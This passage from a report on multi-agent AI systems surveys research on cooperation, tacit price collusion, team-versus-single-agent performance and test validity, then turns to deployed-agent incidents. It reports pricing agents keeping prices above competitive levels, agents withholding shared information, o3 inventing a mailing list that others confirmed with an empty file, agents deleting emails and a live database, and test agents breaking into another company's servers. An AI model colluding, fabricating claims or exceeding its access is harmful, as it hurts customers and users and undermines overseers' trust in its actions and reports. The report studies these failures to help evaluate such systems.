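| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 |

Most of these failures look more like poor planning than clever selfishness. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month got 20 tonnes each, but could have caught 120 tonnes each over the year. Even a completely selfish agent that planned ahead would have avoided this. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

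Discussion helped the agents conserve the resource. When the researchers removed it for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%. Groups also survived four months longer on average when each agent was told that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The researchers call this universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But the reminder also told the agents the sustainable amount, so some of the gain may have come from not having to calculate it.

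### Whether more capable models cooperate more

Better planning should prevent many of the failures in GovSim, but it could also help an agent exploit the others. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, looked for this effect in a public-goods game. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent that contributed c tokens received

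(20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / (number of members).

In a group of seven, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent therefore earns most by contributing nothing, yet if all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if none contribute. Agents could also choose each round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

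| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The models trained to reason step by step contributed less than the others. But more reasoning effort raised o3-mini's average contribution, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The prompts also didn't give the agents a goal, so a model that contributed little may have assumed it was supposed to collect as many tokens as possible.

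*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by telling six models to maximise their own points. One of its four games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does.

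When agents played only once, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored worst. The newer models cooperated less because they were better at doing what the researchers had asked.

Without such an instruction, cooperation varies 48-fold between the most and least cooperative models, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

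How much a model cooperates also depends on its partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models from different developers cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The length of the history a model is given can also affect cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), one model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when given one past round and 25% when given 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, however long the history.

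More capable models therefore aren't reliably more or less cooperative. They seem to follow their goals and incentives more closely, so an organisation that gives its agents conflicting targets can't count on a more capable model to resolve the conflict.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Cooperation between agents can harm others. Fishing agents preserve the lake's fish by limiting their catch, but sellers that avoid competing keep prices high for their customers. When sellers do this without making an agreement, it is called tacit collusion.

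In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested for collusion in a simulated market with two sellers whose products cost 1 each to supply. Ordinary competition would lead both to charge 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They didn't suggest cooperating, and the agents couldn't send messages, but each could see the other's past prices.

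Over 300 rounds, agents running on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level, and a few words in their prompts affected how far above. They charged 1.69 on average when the prompt noted that a lower price usually sells more, and charged more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, when it repeated the profit goal instead. In February 2026, a repeat with GPT-5.2 and the profit-goal prompt produced an average price of 1.79.

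In their notes, the agents occasionally warned against starting a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. It charged about 0.04 more on average, so concern about price wars raises prices, but the increase measured here accounts for only a small part of the gap.

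High prices can also arise for other reasons. Economists usually say a cartel exists only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others, since otherwise each member would gain by undercutting. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a market partway through a run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will also charge 1.63 in the next round.

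Even without a cartel, a rival that only wanted the best profit in the current round would match 29% to 44% of a price cut. Only one of nine prompted agents, running on GPT-5.2, reacted strongly enough to count as punishing the cut. Others followed rules of thumb that ignored the market. Qwen3-8B, for example, priced far above the monopoly level, but dropped to about that level when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, a change of units that shouldn't affect a seller with a real strategy.

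Customers pay too much whether an agent keeps prices high because it misjudges the market or because it threatens its rivals. A misjudgment also costs the agent's own firm money, so the firm has a reason to fix it. Threats may earn the firm more, so it may have little reason to stop them.

The way a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer, so prices should fall almost to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

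When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two types, some markets settled into a third pattern. One agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost. A regulator that examined only the prompts and models would miss these differences.

Agents can also raise prices by limiting supply. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market with five firms run by GPT-4. The four largest produced less than they would have under ordinary competition, and all five earned at least as much profit as they would have under it. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market among themselves without being told to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that high prices are less stable when different kinds of agents compete, although a difference in model size alone has little effect.

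The best-known field evidence comes from pricing software that used no language models. Fish and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in which profit margins rose after stations adopted such software. The concern therefore isn't confined to simulations, but language-model agents work differently, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. Fish and colleagues also report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative-AI pricing tools.

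### Contracts, reputations, quotas and punishments

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. In the table, 0% means the agents earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated.

| Arrangement | How it works | Gain from cooperation achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
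| Reputation, long record | Partners change, and each agent also sees the records of its partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, short record | Partners change, and each agent sees its partner's recent actions | 32% |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

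A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree that an agent that defects against a cooperating partner must give that partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points for cooperating. An agent that cooperates while the other defects gets 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point it would get by defecting too. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does.

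Repeating the game encourages cooperation because an agent that defects risks losing its partner's cooperation in later rounds. In the experiment, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two agents that always cooperate can expect 10 points each. If an agent defects at the start and its partner then defects for the rest of the game, the first agent can expect 3 points from the first round and 4 from the others, or 7 in total.

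Reputation could work in the same way, since later partners may be wary of an agent that has defected. But the models used it badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and more information about past behaviour made the results worse.

The researchers also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models scored best. With no arrangement, the gain from cooperation fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%, because agents that handled the arrangement poorly disappeared. Competition between models can therefore increase cooperation or nearly eliminate it, depending on the rules.

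An organisation that owns all the agents can easily enforce contracts between them. The retailer could charge the stock agent's budget for every dollar tied up in unsold goods, and the cash agent's budget for every sale lost to a delay. Each agent would then bear the costs it now passes to the other. However, a contract between competing sellers that punished low prices would be a cartel.

A quota is simpler still. Software could refuse any catch above 10 tonnes, and the lake would survive whatever the agents' goals were. But the owner has to know the right limit and update it when conditions change. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents set their own rules. Five agents shared a lake like the one in GovSim, but each needed 7 tonnes a round to stay in the game. They could propose and vote on laws written as short computer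 programs. Almost half of the proposals were catch limits, and about a third of those passed.

When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% if the agents made their own laws. The increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five, almost no group succeeded with or without laws, since a quota can't make up for a shortage. Giving the group a reserve at the start raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%, because the agents could vote to share it out.

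Punishment also lowers a group's earnings. In the public-goods game, an agent could spend one token to take three from another. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more than half its tokens, yet earned only 37 tokens a round, including the 20 it was given to spend on rewards and punishments. Each agent would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The punishments probably took more from the group than cooperation added. Llama 3.3 70B, which contributed most, almost always rewarded other agents rather than punishing them.

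### Whether one owner can simply align the targets

A company that owns every agent can try the seemingly easier option of giving them all the same target. If the retailer told both agents to maximise its total profit, the stock agent would have no reason to split orders and lose the bulk discount. This removes the most obvious cause of the conflict, but agents may not pursue a shared target just because their instructions contain one.

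Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this under very easy conditions. Ten agents running on the same model had 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task required four pieces of information, which other agents often held, and a public directory listed which agent had each piece. Sharing carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

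They then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, so the agents only had to answer. In the other, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished work. The table shows the tasks each group completed as a share of what perfect play would achieve.

| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
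|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The agents running on o3 did very well when software answered for them, so they understood the task. They did badly when they had to help others. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it.

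The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but did much worse when software made the requests, possibly because the volume overwhelmed them. Across the eight models in the study, general ability did not predict how well a group did.

The agents' targets were also less aligned than the instructions suggest, because the game still recorded revenue separately for each agent and an agent earned nothing by helping another. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information. Models that had struggled to carry out the task benefited more from explicit instructions to ask for what they needed, answer requests and submit work immediately. A company that announces a shared goal but still scores each agent on its own output may see similar behaviour.

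Even an agent that pursues total profit needs to know how its actions affect that profit. Reid and colleagues point out that agents often can't see the wider consequences of their decisions. The stock agent may not know what it costs the retailer to borrow money, and the cash agent may not know how many customers leave for good when a product sells out. Both could aim at the same profit and still disagree about every order. To avoid this, they would need to share information as well as a target, or a single agent would need to make both decisions.

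The owner also cannot align the targets of agents outside its organisation. In their 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues warn that misaligned incentives cause new failures when several organisations put agents into one environment, because no single organisation controls the whole system. A supplier's agent will not adopt the retailer's profit as its goal, so the two firms have to rely on contracts and agreed rules.

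### How well the games represent work

Games make conflicts easy to measure because everyone knows the possible actions and the reward for each. A purchasing agent has many more choices, nobody may know the best outcome, and its work rarely resembles a famous game. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect the reason is that the game is simple or common in the models' training text. A model that recognises the game may repeat a well-known answer that it wouldn't reach in an unfamiliar dispute over a budget.

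Some apparent generosity may also be habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding that models' contributions to a public good can stay the same even when the good returns nothing, which suggests they weren't weighing the benefits to the group. It also notes that models may split money equally because half is the most obvious number to choose, rather than out of fairness.

Prompt wording can change the results as much as the rules do. Changing one or two sentences changed how much the pricing agents charged. In one of Rehm's tests, adding a single sentence raised the share of agents willing to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with a company's own instructions.

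Reid and colleagues suggest that the retailer run its actual agents through several months of simulated purchasing. It would record each agent's score and total profit, and use a language model to label each change to an order as cooperative, hostile or an attempt to get around a rule. If both agents kept meeting their targets while profit fell and $9,999 orders became more common, the retailer would have found the conflict before it spent any money.

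## Tests of whole systems: teams against single agents, and what the results can predict

A team of agents can suffer from all six failure modes and still be worth using if a single agent would fail more often at the same work. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a team with a single agent. They also suggest comparing it with a human team, with the best possible result if it is known, and with the team's own results from its first weeks of use. The last comparison would reveal a gradual decline.

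### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds.
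- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and task instructions. The table shows average success rates on six sets of tasks.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
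| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

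Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but they did 81% better on financial analysis and 70% worse in Minecraft. The smaller differences may be due to chance, especially for software repair and command-line jobs, where each combination of model and arrangement was tested on only 20 tasks.

Teams gained most where the work split naturally. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the object. Only the third was necessary, because a single agent could do the first two jobs almost instantly.

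Kim and colleagues say they matched the computing budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their efficiency figures don't fit this. The single agent achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the centralised team 21.5, at almost the same success rate, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison gave the teams an advantage, and their losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

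Teams help less when a single agent already does well, and of the study's results, this one held up best in the statistical checks. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, although the decentralised teams still gained a little on office work.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how this could happen in a debate. Suppose a share p of the agents are right before a round. The round turns a wrong agent right with probability a, and a right agent wrong with probability b. The share of right agents then changes by

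(1 − p) · a − p · b,

which is negative if p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts out 60% right improves to 66%, but a group that starts out 90% right falls to 84%. The formula assumes that these chances don't depend on how many peers are right, which the peer-pressure experiments contradict, but it shows why the same discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

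Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict which arrangement would do best. It was right for 87% of the combinations they had held back from the same six sets of tasks. They then tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research, and for each of them it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The study's often-quoted error figures are easy to misread because they come from two different measures. The task-level factor compares how often tasks fail:

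(share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks one agent fails)

A factor of 1.2 means that the team fails 20% more tasks. The trace-level factor is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. The task-level factors in the table are calculated from the study's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
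|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues give the task-level factor as about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply. By either estimate, independent agents failed somewhat more tasks than a single agent. A factor of 17.2 would be impossible at the task level because the single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks.

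The mistake is easy to make because the paper also describes the 17.2 as the result of individual mistakes that cascade to the final output. The figure is hard to interpret even as an estimate of extra work, because independent agents have the highest factor although they exchange no messages and the study records no coordination failures among them. The trace-level factor by itself also had no statistically significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

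The poor result for independent agents is also weak evidence about how well voting works. The system only joined their outputs together, so two agents with the correct answer couldn't outvote a third that made a mistake.

### Giving one agent the same budget

A team makes many calls to a model, and a single agent could use the same calls to try a question several times. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the difference with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 combinations of model and test:

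- A single answer was right 67.0% of the time.
- A debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time.
- A majority vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time.

Despite the debate's apparent gain of 4.5 percentage points, taking the most common of the answers its five agents gave before debating would have been more accurate and used less computation.

Debate is expensive because every agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

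KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

separate answers. Here r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the question it reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore proposes crediting a team with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. If a baseline that used no more resources than the team does equally well, the team has shown no gain. In nine published studies, teams were on average 3.2 points less accurate than a single answer, and 4.2 points less accurate than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget. Among the comparisons that also had a repeated-answer baseline, teams beat a single answer in 123, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against repeated answers.

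A gain on one test can also be misleading. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised GPT-4.1's score on short coding exercises by 9.67 points, but across all ten tests, debate lowered accuracy by 1.96 points and used 1.39 times as many tokens as one agent.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that required several facts, with equal limits on thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 42.3%. The teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

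Their explanation comes from information theory. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender read, so a single agent that uses all the material perfectly can do at least as well as any team that passes summaries. Real models use the material imperfectly, and when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, a chain of agents beat the single agent.

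Tran and Kiela also note that Anthropic attributes much of the apparent advantage of teams to extra computing. This may explain part of the large lead that Anthropic reported for its team of research agents over a single agent. An organisation may be willing to pay for more computing, but it should first check whether one agent could use the same budget better.

### When splitting a long task pays

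Teams are more likely to outperform a single agent on long tasks, because the single agent has to work with a growing record of its own work. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this disadvantage against the information that agents lose at each handoff. In their running example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its chance of a mistake rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

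Suppose a new agent takes over after every five transactions, working from a short summary. The table shows the chance that the whole ledger is correct, calculated from their formula. The third column uses their assumption that each handoff ruins about 2% of runs, and the last column shows the effect of much worse handoffs.

| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agents, 2% lost per handoff | Fresh agents, 18% lost per handoff |
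|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 0.5% |

With good handoffs, splitting the work soon pays. With bad ones, it pays only on very long tasks, where both arrangements usually fail anyway.

These error rates are invented, but Anchan and Sen also ran a real ledger task with one model. They measured how single agents' performance declined as ledgers grew longer and how much was lost in handoffs, then predicted that splitting the task among agents would beat using a single agent on ledgers longer than about 10 transactions. It did at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted turning point is untested.

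Anchan and Sen cite two larger successes. Meyerson and colleagues split a puzzle into a million single steps, took a vote on each one, and finished without an error. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a division of labour designed by experts raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed teams failed at it. Both results support splitting a task when someone knows where to split it.

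### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a team of about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
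2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.
5. One group found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

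The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Being able to check the answer probably made a large difference. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts has one chance in a thousand of producing a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. About ten attempts will be correct, and a computer can pick them out. Without a checker, those ten would be hard to find among the 9,990 wrong ones, and a majority vote would almost certainly choose wrongly. The real agents shared ideas, so their attempts weren't independent, but checking still kept wrong ideas from spoiling the result, even though they wasted computing.

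Other conditions were unusual too. The agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and pursued different approaches at once, while people moved ideas and resources between groups. OpenAI reports no comparison with a single agent, so its account doesn't show how much the agents gained from working together. They certainly saved time. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent would have needed about a century to put in the same hours.

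Few office tasks have a checker as good as Lean. Tests can catch many faults in a program, but no software can prove that a sales forecast is right before the company orders materials. Lean also checked only the proof. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation to control what the agents did while they looked for it.

### Testing a system in stages

Since results vary so much with the task, an organisation has to test its own team on its own work. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more possible harm than the one before. The retailer whose stock and cash agents fought over orders could proceed like this:

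1. **Simulation:** the agents buy from imaginary suppliers in a simplified shop, over many simulated months.
2. **Sandbox:** they use the retailer's real software with copies of its data, but no order leaves the building.
3. **Pilot:** they buy real stock for one small product line, and a manager approves every order.
4. **Monitored use:** they take over the remaining products, while staff watch for known problems and customers can report new ones.

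If the agents split orders in the pilot but never did so in the simulation, the retailer should find out why before it continues. A pilot can also make the agents look better than they are, because a manager who approves every order may settle conflicts between them without noticing. Those conflicts may return when the manager stops checking every order.

The simulation should run long enough for the agents to adapt to each other. It should be repeated many times, because the same starting point can lead to different results, and it should use the agents exactly as the retailer will deploy them. Reid and colleagues warn that changing the wording of a prompt or adding one tool in effect creates a different agent. The retailer would therefore have to repeat at least some tests after every such change.

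### Five kinds of validity

A test is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, which the table illustrates with examples based on theirs.

| Validity | Question | How a test can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Every agent in a coordination test has the same information, although real agents will not. |
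| Criterion | Does the score predict a real outcome? | Agents that do well on basic coding tasks fail on the harder programs the company needs. |
| Construct | Does the test measure what it claims to measure? | A test of coordination counts messages that express agreement, so agents that conform get high scores. |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | An agent is greedy in the prisoner's dilemma but fair when it negotiates over a real budget. |
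| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | A company switches on a system because of a test that missed a critical failure. |

The scaling study shows why these distinctions are useful. Reading its figure of 17.2 as a multiple of wrong answers is an error of construct validity, because the figure measures something else. Its formula wrongly selected the hybrid team for newer models, which is a problem of external validity. A company using either result to choose its agents would also have to consider the consequences of being wrong, which are much worse for hospital referrals than for lunch orders.

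### No failures in 300 runs

Even a valid test can miss a rare failure. Suppose a team completes 300 independent simulated runs without failing. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and higher rates would make that chance even smaller. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but a 1% rate would still mean about 50 failures in 5,000 tasks.

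For n independent runs without a failure, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 5,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

The bound accounts for chance, but a simulation may also be easier than real work. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for this by multiplying the failure rate observed in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger the less an organisation trusts the simulation. With three failures in 300 runs and a factor of 5, the estimated failure rate in real use is 1% × 5 = 5%.

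Multiplying the observed failure rate doesn't work when the team has had no failures, because the estimate is zero whether the test had one run or 3,000. Multiplying the upper bound avoids this. After 300 runs without a failure, a factor of 5 gives about 5%, or 250 failures in 5,000 tasks. After 3,000 such runs, it gives 0.5%, or 25 failures. The upper bound is also the more cautious choice when there were some failures. Three failures in 300 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%, so the same factor would give 13% instead of 5%. The factor is still a judgement, which the retailer could revise once it has results from the pilot.

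The calculation also requires independent runs that resemble the work the team will do. Suppose the 300 runs are ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the team fails. The retailer then has only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a particular failure to show that it occurs less than once in 10,000 tasks. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues therefore prefer stress tests, in which testers cut a communication channel, withhold a vital fact or add a malfunctioning agent. Such tests can reveal a dangerous weakness in a few runs, but they can't show how often ordinary work will trigger it.

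## Deployed agents: what public experiments and incidents show

Records of deployed agents could show how often they fail in practice, which tests can't, but few such records are public. In 2025, Reid and colleagues expected this shortage to last until a system failed spectacularly in public, which they thought would happen soon. Less than a year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

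### What reaches the public record

The best-known collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, include a harm only once it is public. In their 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues point out that this leaves out the subtle failures that companies regularly find internally, which would be the most useful to study. Their two examples of failures that did become public each involve a single agent. One agent deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta, and a coding agent deleted a live database.

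Selective reporting can make harm to outsiders look far more common than it is. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures in a year, of which 990 only waste time or money inside a company and 10 harm outsiders. If 8 of the 10 reach a database but only 2 of the 990 do, 80% of the recorded failures will involve harm to outsiders, although the true share is 1%. The database also leaves out tasks that agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

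This bias probably affects the six failure modes unequally. A misunderstanding between agents that emptied a customer's bank account would make the news, but the public would not hear about a panel of agents that all went along with a mediocre marketing plan, and even the company might never notice.

The AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, has produced failures of both kinds. One of its agents sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email. He was furious, and as Willison describes, people were soon discussing the email on two popular technology forums. Earlier, its agents had spent days looking for a mailing list that didn't exist. The search harmed nobody outside the project, and the public knows about it only because AI Digest publishes what its agents do.

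### The mailing list that never existed

In the AI Village, agents from several companies share a group chat open to visitors. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory it writes itself. In mid-2025 the agents ran for two hours a day, and four of them set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The four were o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

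*The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, an account by the operator, AI Village, describes how o3 first invented a budget for the event. Sonnet then negotiated with a venue that turned out to cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have. Later, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. The table shows what followed and which failure modes were probably involved.

| What happened | Likely mode |
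|---|---|
| o3 mentions a list of 93 contacts that doesn't exist | An ordinary error by one agent |
| o3 tells Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet creates an empty file with a matching name | Communication failure |
| The other agents accept that the list exists | Cascade |
| All four search for it for four days, although several people tell them it never existed | Cascade, perhaps with conformity bias |
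| Opus "rebuilds" the list from its own mailbox and ends up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk | Cascade |

Sonnet could have stopped the cascade by replying that it had found no list. Instead, its empty file made the claim more believable. Reid and colleagues write that every agent that came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real.

The agents' memories then helped to preserve the mistake. AI Village reports that the other agents tended to take claims at face value and write them down as facts. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a 2026 article on the same project, such mistakes last because agents repeatedly summarise their records until only the conclusion remains. An agent that reads the conclusion later can't tell that no observation supported it.

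Conformity's role is less clear. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement". But in the peer-pressure experiments, a model gives up an answer it had reached alone, and nothing in the published account suggests that the other agents had a view about the list before o3 mentioned it. If sycophancy were the only cause, the agents would also have agreed with the people who corrected them. They may have had some reason to discount what visitors told them, though, because other visitors had used the chat to distract them, for example by encouraging them to look at pictures of cats.

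True information didn't always spread so well. Gemini emailed all the other agents an image for the event, and they ignored it. AI Digest was still trying to work out why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't.

The two accounts differ on how the search ended. According to AI Village, the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, whereas Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in. Reid and colleagues, like AI Digest, put the waste at more than eight hours. The agents ran for only about eight hours in four days, so this figure probably includes time spent on other work.

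The team's weakness began with o3, which was unreliable even by itself and made things up much more often than the others. It was also influential, directing other agents more often than they directed it, by a wider margin than any of the six other early models in AI Digest's figures. In the fault-injection experiments, errors also spread further from an agent at the centre of a team. AI Digest eventually removed o3 from the Village, on 28 November 2025 according to the model's profile page. The inventions were probably mistakes rather than lies. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest reports that it had run 16 models without noticing one that stated an intention to lie and then did so.

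Nobody ran o3 alone for comparison, but it might well have invented the same list and searched for it on its own. That would have wasted one agent's time instead of four agents', and no other agent would have created a file that seemed to confirm the claim.

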